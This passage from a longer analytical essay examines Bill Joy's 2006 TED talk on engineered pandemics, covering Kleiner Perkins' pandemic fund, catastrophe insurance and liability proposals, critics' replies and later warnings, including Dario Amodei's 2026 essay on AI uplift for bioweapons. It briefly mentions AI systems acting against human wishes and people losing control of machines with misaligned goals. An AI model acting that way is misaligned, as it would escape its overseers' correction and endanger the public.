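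The partners dealt with the problem by investing only in companies with products they could also sell when there was no pandemic, as Beth Seidenberg, who helped run the fund, explained in *Silicon Valley's earlier effort to stop pandemics like Ebola* (Primack, 2014). This was sensible for investors, but the fund would not pay for defences that were useful only in a pandemic, which are the ones markets are most likely to neglect.

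Besides BioCryst, the fund invested $12.5 million in the vaccine maker Novavax, according to Fenwick, the law firm on the deal. It also put $6 million into Juvaris BioTherapeutics for flu and pneumonia vaccines and invested in Trius, an antibiotics company that later sold for more than $700 million. Seidenberg said returns would be "fine", but Kleiner Perkins never raised a second pandemic fund. She said the firm had decided to stop raising small specialised funds of any kind.

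Peramivir received emergency approval in the United States during the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and full approval in 2014, well after the couple of years Joy had mentioned. Like Tamiflu, it blocks an enzyme that coronaviruses do not have, so it did not help against COVID-19. Several of the gaps remained when that pandemic began. The virus had been spreading in Wuhan for weeks before anyone identified it. The CDC's first test kits were faulty, which delayed testing in American laboratories for most of February 2020. No approved antiviral worked against the disease at the start, and Pfizer's Paxlovid became available only in December 2021.

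Fast vaccines were the great exception. Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March 2020, nine weeks after Chinese scientists posted the virus's genome online, the kind of publication Joy wanted to restrict. The fund had not invested in Moderna. It had backed Novavax, whose vaccine reached Europe only at the end of 2021 and the United States in the summer of 2022. Axios' *The legacy of Kleiner Perkins' 2006 pandemic fund* notes two smaller contributions: BioCryst began testing another antiviral on COVID-19 patients, and the owner of Breathe Technologies, a company the fund had backed, increased production of its portable ventilator. BioCryst gave up on the drug as a COVID-19 treatment before the end of 2020.

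The partners may have achieved more by lobbying in Washington than by investing. Seidenberg went there once or twice a month to press for a federal agency that would develop and buy treatments for health emergencies. Congress created that agency, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), in 2006. In 2020, BARDA awarded Moderna $483 million. It is hard to judge from Seidenberg's own account how much the lobbying mattered, but BARDA could pay for things that investors would not.

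### Catastrophe insurance

Joy said that progress in education, the environment and pandemic defence would not solve the larger problem in his *Wired* essay, because even with better defences a few people could still abuse new tools. He therefore turned to policy, starting with markets.

Joy proposed that anyone whose work could cause a catastrophe should have to buy insurance against it. The insurer's actuaries would set a premium that reflected the danger. A company could lower its premium by working more safely, and it would abandon a project if the premium exceeded the expected profit. Joy thought this would work better than regulation. He suggested that a drug company should be able to sell a new medicine without a regulator's approval if it could convince an actuary that the medicine was safe. He described the result to Huang as "both less regulation and more accountability".

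He had been working on the idea for some time. Heron's *Bill Joy in NYT* summarises an interview Joy gave to the *New York Times Magazine* the year after he left Sun. In that version, scientific peers would decide which research was risky enough to need insurance, and guilds of scientists could also refuse a company access to dangerous data. By 2006 Joy had dropped the peers and guilds and relied mainly on actuaries.

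Insurers can do this well when accidents are common and limited. In the 19th century, American boiler insurers sent inspectors to their customers' factories because every explosion they prevented saved them money. They also had many explosions to learn from. Insurers would have a harder time with a man-made pandemic, which would be rare and ruinous.

Suppose a biotechnology company's work carries a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The fair premium, before the insurer's costs and profit, is the chance multiplied by the loss, or $10 million a year. But a company with $100 million in assets would go bankrupt after losing that much, so its own expected loss is only $1,000 a year. It has almost no financial reason to be careful or to buy insurance, so Joy was right that the insurance would have to be compulsory.

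Compulsory insurance moves the problem to the insurer. An insurer with $10 billion could pay only 1 percent of the claim before it too went bankrupt, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. It could expect a profit from selling the company a policy for a little more than that, although a price that reflected the danger would be about a hundred times higher. The company would meet the insurance requirement, but the public would bear 99 percent of the loss. Coker noticed this problem in November 2008, during the banking crisis. He rather liked Joy's idea, given his low opinion of American regulators, but he observed that nothing stopped insurers from taking a chance and running up debts they could never repay, as so many banks had. To prevent that, a government would have to regulate how much money insurers hold, which would bring back some of the regulation Joy wanted to avoid.

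Another weakness is that nobody has the records needed to tell whether the true chance is 1 in 10,000 or the lower figure assumed earlier. At 1 in 10,000, the fair premium rises to $100 million, which is everything the company owns.

Joy had encountered a version of the objection in 2000, when he cited Forrest on strict liability and the loss of the biosphere. Forrest concluded that under strict liability nobody should, in theory, ever develop nanotechnology, and added that if civilisation were destroyed, nobody would be left to collect damages. He also gave a more practical reason for preferring a regulator. Alternatives to regulation had worked when people understood the risks well and the potential liability was large enough to make companies careful, but people might not understand the risks of nanotechnology well enough.

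The worked example suggests Forrest was too optimistic about the second. He assumed unlimited liability would frighten developers away, but bankruptcy limits what they can lose, so they are more likely to take the risk than to avoid it. In Joy's favour, a pandemic leaves survivors who can sue and a loss that someone can at least estimate, so insurance suits the narrower danger of 2006 better than the extinction he feared in 2000. He did not explain in the talk why he had changed his mind about insurance.

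Governments have found a partial answer for nuclear power. Since 1957 American law has made the operators of nuclear plants buy private insurance. They now also share a second layer of cover, which brings the total to about $16 billion per accident, and the law caps their liability at that amount. Rakhlin, in *Regulating Nanotechnology*, proposed a compulsory scheme for nanotechnology that would also combine private and public insurance. Such schemes guarantee victims some compensation, but premiums based on a capped loss understate the danger of accidents whose losses exceed the cap.

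A bigger difficulty for Joy's scheme is that terrorists, the people he feared most, don't buy insurance. The scheme could reach them only indirectly, through the companies that supply them, and only if the law held those companies liable for the terrorists' crimes. Insurers also dislike that kind of risk. After 11 September many of them stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress had to promise that the government would pay most of the losses from a very large attack.

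Making companies pay for harm can also discourage the defences Joy wanted. A vaccine maker earns only a small part of what its product is worth to society, so if it must pay for every injury, it may decide not to make the vaccine. In December 2005, two months before the talk, Congress passed a law that lets the health secretary protect makers of pandemic drugs and vaccines from most lawsuits, and the government later used it for the COVID-19 vaccines. For drug approval, the actuary would still need clinical trial results, and companies run large trials mainly because regulators demand them.

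Others have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence. Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, who founded a company to insure AI systems, argued in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025) that insurers should help write safety standards, audit developers against them and charge less for safer systems. Established insurers have been more cautious. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies, and in January 2026 new standard wording made it easier to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers that may exclude a risk do not have to price it, which is another reason a scheme like Joy's would need to be compulsory.

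### Personal liability

Joy also wanted the law to hold individuals accountable. He said that scientists, technologists, businessmen and engineers had no personal responsibility for the consequences of their actions. This was too sweeping even in 2006, because courts could already punish negligent engineers and executives. It was closer to the truth for a scientist whose published work someone else later misused.

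Personal liability would pay for less of the damage from a catastrophe than corporate liability, because individuals have fewer assets than companies. In the example above, a scientist with $1 million would face an expected loss of $10 a year. Prison or the loss of a career might deter people whom a fine would not, and could make researchers more careful about how they store and ship pathogens. Personal liability is harder to apply to publication. A court would have to decide whether a biologist who published a sequence could have foreseen what a stranger would do with it years later, and whether the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. A rule strict enough to convict in such a case would probably also discourage vaccine research, and it would do little to deter an attacker who expected to die.

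## Reception, and the talk's place among early warnings

Joy's talk attracted little notice when he gave it. Conference tickets cost roughly $4,000, Ethan Zuckerman noted in *Your chance to watch the best of TED*, so most people could learn about the talks only from bloggers and journalists. Chris Anderson invited Zuckerman partly hoping he would blog about the talks. But Zuckerman aimed to arrive in time for Al Gore and got there during the act before, according to his post *Al Gore. Quieter than the Children of Uganda* (2006). He probably missed Joy, who told the audience they would hear from Gore "very shortly".

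Delamothe (2006) described the conference for the medical journal BMJ in *TED 2006*. He called the first afternoon mostly doom and gloom and praised Gore's "barnstorming performance". He named well over a dozen speakers, including Negroponte and Brilliant, but not Joy.

TED began putting talks online later in 2006. Readers of MetaFilter's *Larry Brilliant's call for pandemic "Early Warning System"* (2006) were discussing Brilliant's video by the end of August, more than two years before Joy's appeared. TED's site lists about 608,000 views for Joy's talk and nearly 1.5 million for Brilliant's *My wish* (2006). Brilliant's video had been online longer and he had won a TED Prize, so the gap is weak evidence of which talk people found more convincing.

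The few responses to Joy's video were mild. Chris Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, quoted it at some length in *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk* and called it "a useful discussion to have", whether or not her readers agreed with him. Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, found Joy more even-handed than in 2000 and called him a "cautiously optimistic agnostic". That description fits most of the talk but not the end, where Joy asked an audience that valued free speech to accept limits on information. He admitted that this would be especially hard for scientists, who still remembered what the church had done to Galileo.

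The essay had caused a much bigger stir than the talk, whose narrower argument and milder remedy gave critics much less to be angry about. Danaylov recalls a huge outcry in which critics called Joy a Luddite and linked him to Kaczynski. Kurzweil thought the warnings were not entirely new and attributed the attention to Joy's standing as a technologist. He compared it to the reaction when George Soros, who had made his fortune trading currencies, mildly criticised unrestrained capitalism. In his post *Bill Joy*, Russell Coker, who thought better of the essay in 2008 than he had in 2000, blamed its poor reception on its focus on the negative.

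### Replies to the essay

Kurzweil accepted that the dangers were real and often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible, but he objected to relinquishing whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology follows from miniaturisation across many industries, so nobody could cancel it as a single project. Giving up biotechnology, he said, would also mean telling cancer patients that nobody would develop their treatments. He further argued that a ban would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

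He preferred what he called fine-grained relinquishment, which rules out particular designs. One example was a Foresight Institute guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a replicator must fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so copying stops if the server stops sending them.

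This answer works well for nanotechnology but poorly for disease, because a virus carries its own instructions. Kurzweil conceded that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology as it exists. The underground argument also has evidence on both sides. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention, but a small group working in hiding loses the colleagues, suppliers and outside criticism that help research go well. Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest that this loss matters a great deal.

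Kurzweil took some comfort from the record of computer viruses. He estimated that their damage was less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit from computers and networks, and he expected people to respond far more intensely to a lethal replicator. They probably would, but a vaccine takes months to make and health workers have to give it to people one at a time, whereas a software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight.

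John Seely Brown, who had directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid criticised Joy's forecasting in *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001). They accused him of tunnel vision for following each technology forward as if nothing around it would impede it. As a warning, they cited the physicist R. M. Langer, who predicted in 1940 that uranium-235 would power homes and that cars would have reactors the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but cost, protest, regulation and technical problems kept the number to about 100.

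Brown and Duguid saw the same thing happening to genetically modified crops. The industry seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years it faced boycotts, opposition from lawmakers, and farmers who tore up their own fields. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified corn, then faced hundreds of millions in costs to deal with contaminated crops. Brown and Duguid concluded that the restraints Joy could not find were in society, and they worried that his gloom would discourage people from using them.

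Social constraints work on companies, which need customers, investors and permits, but someone building a pathogen in secret needs none of these. Brown and Duguid's argument therefore has less force against the talk than against the essay, which they read as being more about technology getting out of control than about malicious people using it. Even Langer, who was optimistic about everything else, had worried about uranium reaching "eccentrics and criminals". Joy also moved some way towards his critics, since the remedies he proposed in 2006 were insurance, liability and the rule of law, which are all social constraints.

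They listed software that understands ordinary language, along with strong artificial intelligence, among the things that were "forever-just-around-the-next-corner", but computers now handle ordinary language very well. Past failed forecasts are a reason to doubt a new one, but they don't rule it out.

Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had known Drexler since the 1970s, answered Joy almost line by line in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000). He recalled that he too had been depressed for months about gray goo, until people who tried to design it found it harder than they had imagined. Nobody had built a self-replicating machine in the half century since John von Neumann described one. He also thought Joy had wrongly accepted Kaczynski's premise that people no longer needed for work have no value. Both points are fair, but neither is relevant to the talk.

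The physicist Freeman Dyson replied to Joy in a 2003 review for The New York Review of Books of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's thriller about a swarm of tiny robots. The Kurzweil Library's *The Future Needs Us!* (2003) called Dyson's review a libertarian response to Crichton and Joy. According to Finneran (2003), in *Weapons and Hope*, Dyson borrowed his argument from John Milton. In 1644 many members of Parliament wanted to stop unlicensed printing, which they believed religious fanatics were using to corrupt souls and bring down the political order. Milton agreed that printing could do great mischief but thought its benefits too large to give up, so he favored allowing it and dealing with the misuse afterwards.

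Dyson aimed this at relinquishment, but it applies even better to the talk, since Milton was defending the free circulation of information and Joy was arguing in Monterey for restricting it. The weak point in Milton's argument is that it relies on acting "afterwards". People can argue with a bad book, and a court can punish its printer, but neither remedy stops an epidemic. Joy's case therefore depends on how quickly and widely a given piece of information can do harm, and for most scientific papers Milton's rule is clearly right.

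Pethokoukis, in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, argues that frightening visions like the one in Joy's essay undercut technical progress. The American government's National Nanotechnology Initiative began in 2000 amid talk of Drexler's molecular machines but never pursued them, "possibly" because of the dangers Joy had described. Pethokoukis cites an estimate by the economist Eli Dourado of what this could have cost. If mature nanotechnology had only a 1 percent chance of doubling the world's output of roughly $100 trillion, getting it a year sooner would be worth about $1 trillion.

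This claim has some support. In 2003 the chemist Richard Smalley, an influential backer of the initiative, accused Drexler and people around him of having "scared our children". But Smalley also thought the assembler was chemically impossible, which would have been reason enough not to fund it. Pethokoukis offers no document or official to show that Joy's essay changed a decision. He also counts the absence of such machines as evidence that Joy was not prescient, but if Joy helped to stop the research, their absence is not evidence of whether they would have been dangerous. By 2006, Joy was praising carbon nanotubes on stage and looking for companies to fund.

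### The line of warnings

Joy placed himself in a tradition that he dated to the early 20th century, telling his audience that Russell, Einstein and others had believed the solution lay in "not just the head but the heart". The best-known text by the two men came later, in July 1955, when Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Einstein had signed shortly before his death, warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and urging readers to remember their humanity and forget the rest. Joy's date better fits Russell's short book *Icarus* (1924), in which Russell complained that science had given people more power to indulge their collective passions but no more self-control or kindliness.

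Russell and Einstein feared governments, which can sign treaties, while the biologists who met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a few miles from the hall where Joy spoke, feared accidents in their own experiments. Some of them had called for a pause in certain experiments that joined DNA from different species. At the meeting they replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. This is the best example of relinquishment working, but the pause was narrow, voluntary and brief. Asilomar also offers little guidance on misuse, because the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda.

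Later books surveyed many dangers at once. Drexler in 1986 and John Leslie in *The End of the World* (1996) wrote about hostile people and about machines that might displace humanity, and Joy drew on both. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk below 25 percent. The pandemic Joy described in 2006 falls outside this definition, since he did not expect it to kill everyone or end civilisation for good.

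The closest forerunner of the talk is *Our Final Century* (2003) by the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilisation no better than even odds of reaching 2100. Like Joy, Rees worried about how much harm a few people with biological skills could do. He bet that by the end of 2020 an act of bioterror or a biological error would cause a million casualties in a single event, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later bet against him. COVID-19 killed far more people, but whether it began with a laboratory error is still disputed. Rees had also spoken about humanity's prospects at a TED conference in Oxford in July 2005, seven months before Joy's talk.

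Joy was interested in pandemics before the dispute over the 1918 genome. In *Brainstorm 2004 notes*, Ito (2004) records him listing crises that might draw attention away from terrorism and war. He listed a global pandemic first, then irreversible climate change and the exhaustion of resources such as oil. He also saw a possible benefit, a new respect for natural systems and a focus on health.

Larry Brilliant, who had helped the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox, also spoke about pandemics at the 2006 conference. In *Total Early Detection; Rapid Response*, Brilliant (2006) asked for help building an early warning system on top of a Canadian network that had detected SARS in time for other countries to respond. He wanted its basic information to be free to everyone, in their own language, and independent of any government. He listed Kleiner Perkins among the likely supporters. His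 proposal is compatible with Joy's because a report of an outbreak helps defenders, while a viral genome may also help attackers. But Brilliant's system would be useful against both natural and man-made diseases, whereas Joy's restriction helps only against man-made ones.

Bill Gates made a similar case in 2015. *Bill Gates on a global epidemic* (Lashinsky, 2015) reports that Gates asked the TED audience to worry about "not missiles but microbes". He cited a model in which a flu like the one in 1918 killed 33 million people in under a year, and he put the cost to the world economy at $3 trillion. He proposed a reserve corps of health workers and "germ games" modelled on war games. He mentioned bioterrorism only in passing. Tens of millions of people watched the video of his talk after COVID-19 began.

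Bostrom spoke at the same 2015 conference about machines more intelligent than people and how to keep their goals compatible with human ones. The writer Sam Harris gave a TED talk on the subject in 2016, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, gave one in 2023. Their worry goes back at least to Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines would succeed humans as the dominant form of life. People could lose control of such machines even if they built them with good intentions.

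Joy's essay had contained both fears, and the talk carries only one.

| Warning | Misuse by people | Replacement by machines |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Einstein, 1955 | Yes, by governments | No |
| Asilomar, 1975 | No, accidents | No |
| Drexler, 1986 | Yes | Yes |
| Leslie, 1996 | Yes | Yes |
| Joy's essay, 2000 | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom's paper, 2002 | Yes | Yes |
| Rees, 2003 | Yes | Briefly |
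| Joy's talk, 2006 | Yes | No |
| Brilliant, 2006 | No, mainly natural disease | No |
| Gates, 2015 | In passing | No |
| Bostrom's TED talk, 2015 | No | Yes |

The remedies also differ. Keeping a genome out of a public database might slow an attacker, but it would not stop a machine from pursuing the wrong goal. Anyone who cites the talk as an early warning about artificial intelligence is thinking of the essay.

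### Amodei and the link between skill and restraint

The most prominent recent work to draw on Joy is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. The essay has separate sections on the two fears, one on AI systems that act against human wishes and another on people who use obedient systems to kill. Amodei took the title of the section on misuse, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from Joy's essay, and he quoted Joy on weapons within reach of individuals and small groups. He called Joy prescient but rejected relinquishing broad areas of technology.

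Amodei then added a step that Joy had not stated. Mass killing takes ability and motive, which he thinks rarely occur together. A person able to make and release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable character and a career to lose. Kaczynski, a trained mathematician, was an exception, and apparently so was Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher whom Amodei connects with the anthrax letters of 2001. Most people who want to kill at random lack the skill and discipline. An AI system that could coach them through every step, over weeks or months, would remove that protection.

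A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that among 5 billion adults, one in 100,000 has the skill to start a pandemic and one in 100,000 would like to. That makes 50,000 people in each group. If skill and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.5. If skilled people were only a tenth as likely as others to have the motive, it would fall to 0.05. But if AI gave the skill to just one in 100 of those with the motive, 500 people would have both. The earlier results are small because they multiply two small fractions, and good AI coaching almost removes the fraction for skill.

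The evidence available to Amodei did not show so large an effect. Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that its models might double or triple a would-be attacker's chance of success in several relevant areas, but that chance would still be tiny. He was more worried about the trend. He believed that models without safeguards were approaching the point where someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, could complete the whole process.

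Joy also gave what he considered the best objection to his argument, which is that most lone attackers are disturbed and impatient, may not want a weapon that could infect them, and may never start a project that takes months. He thought this too weak to rely on, since determined terrorists also exist and one success would be enough. That seems right to me as policy, though the size of the risk remains very uncertain.

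Amodei's first defence is closer to what Joy asked for in his 2006 talk than to anything in the 2000 essay. Anthropic runs separate software that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons, which uses close to 5 percent of the computing needed to serve some models. Like Joy's proposals, this limits access to information, but it restricts the help a model gives and leaves published science alone. Amodei argues that genomes were never enough to make a weapon, because key steps and much practical know-how are not available online. The safeguard works only where a company chooses to keep it, and he worries that competitors will drop theirs to save money. He therefore wants laws, starting with rules on transparency. None of his proposals would require him to stop selling the technology he warns about.

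### Joy's forecasts in late 2026

Joy's record on his three technologies is mixed. No one has built a molecular assembler. There has been no engineered plague either, and no individual is known to have started a pandemic, although the tools for doing so have become cheaper and better. His date for intelligent machines, which even friendly readers could dismiss as science fiction in 2000, has held up best.

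Joy thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and that systems better than Nobel laureates in most fields could be one or two years away, or considerably further. By December AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. For intellectual work, Joy's estimate of 2030 now looks about right, or possibly too late. Physical robots are further behind, and none can build a copy of itself.

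Joy was wrong about how computers would become so powerful. He expected molecular electronics to make personal computers a million times as powerful. A top graphics card of 2025 is some tens of thousands of times as fast as a desktop computer of 2000, and it contains no molecular electronics. Progress in AI came from running many thousands of such chips together and training software on vast amounts of human writing. That takes enormous data centres, which few organisations can afford, so building the most advanced AI resembles a 20th-century nuclear programme more than the garage technology Joy described. But once a company has published a trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it, and nobody can recall the copies.
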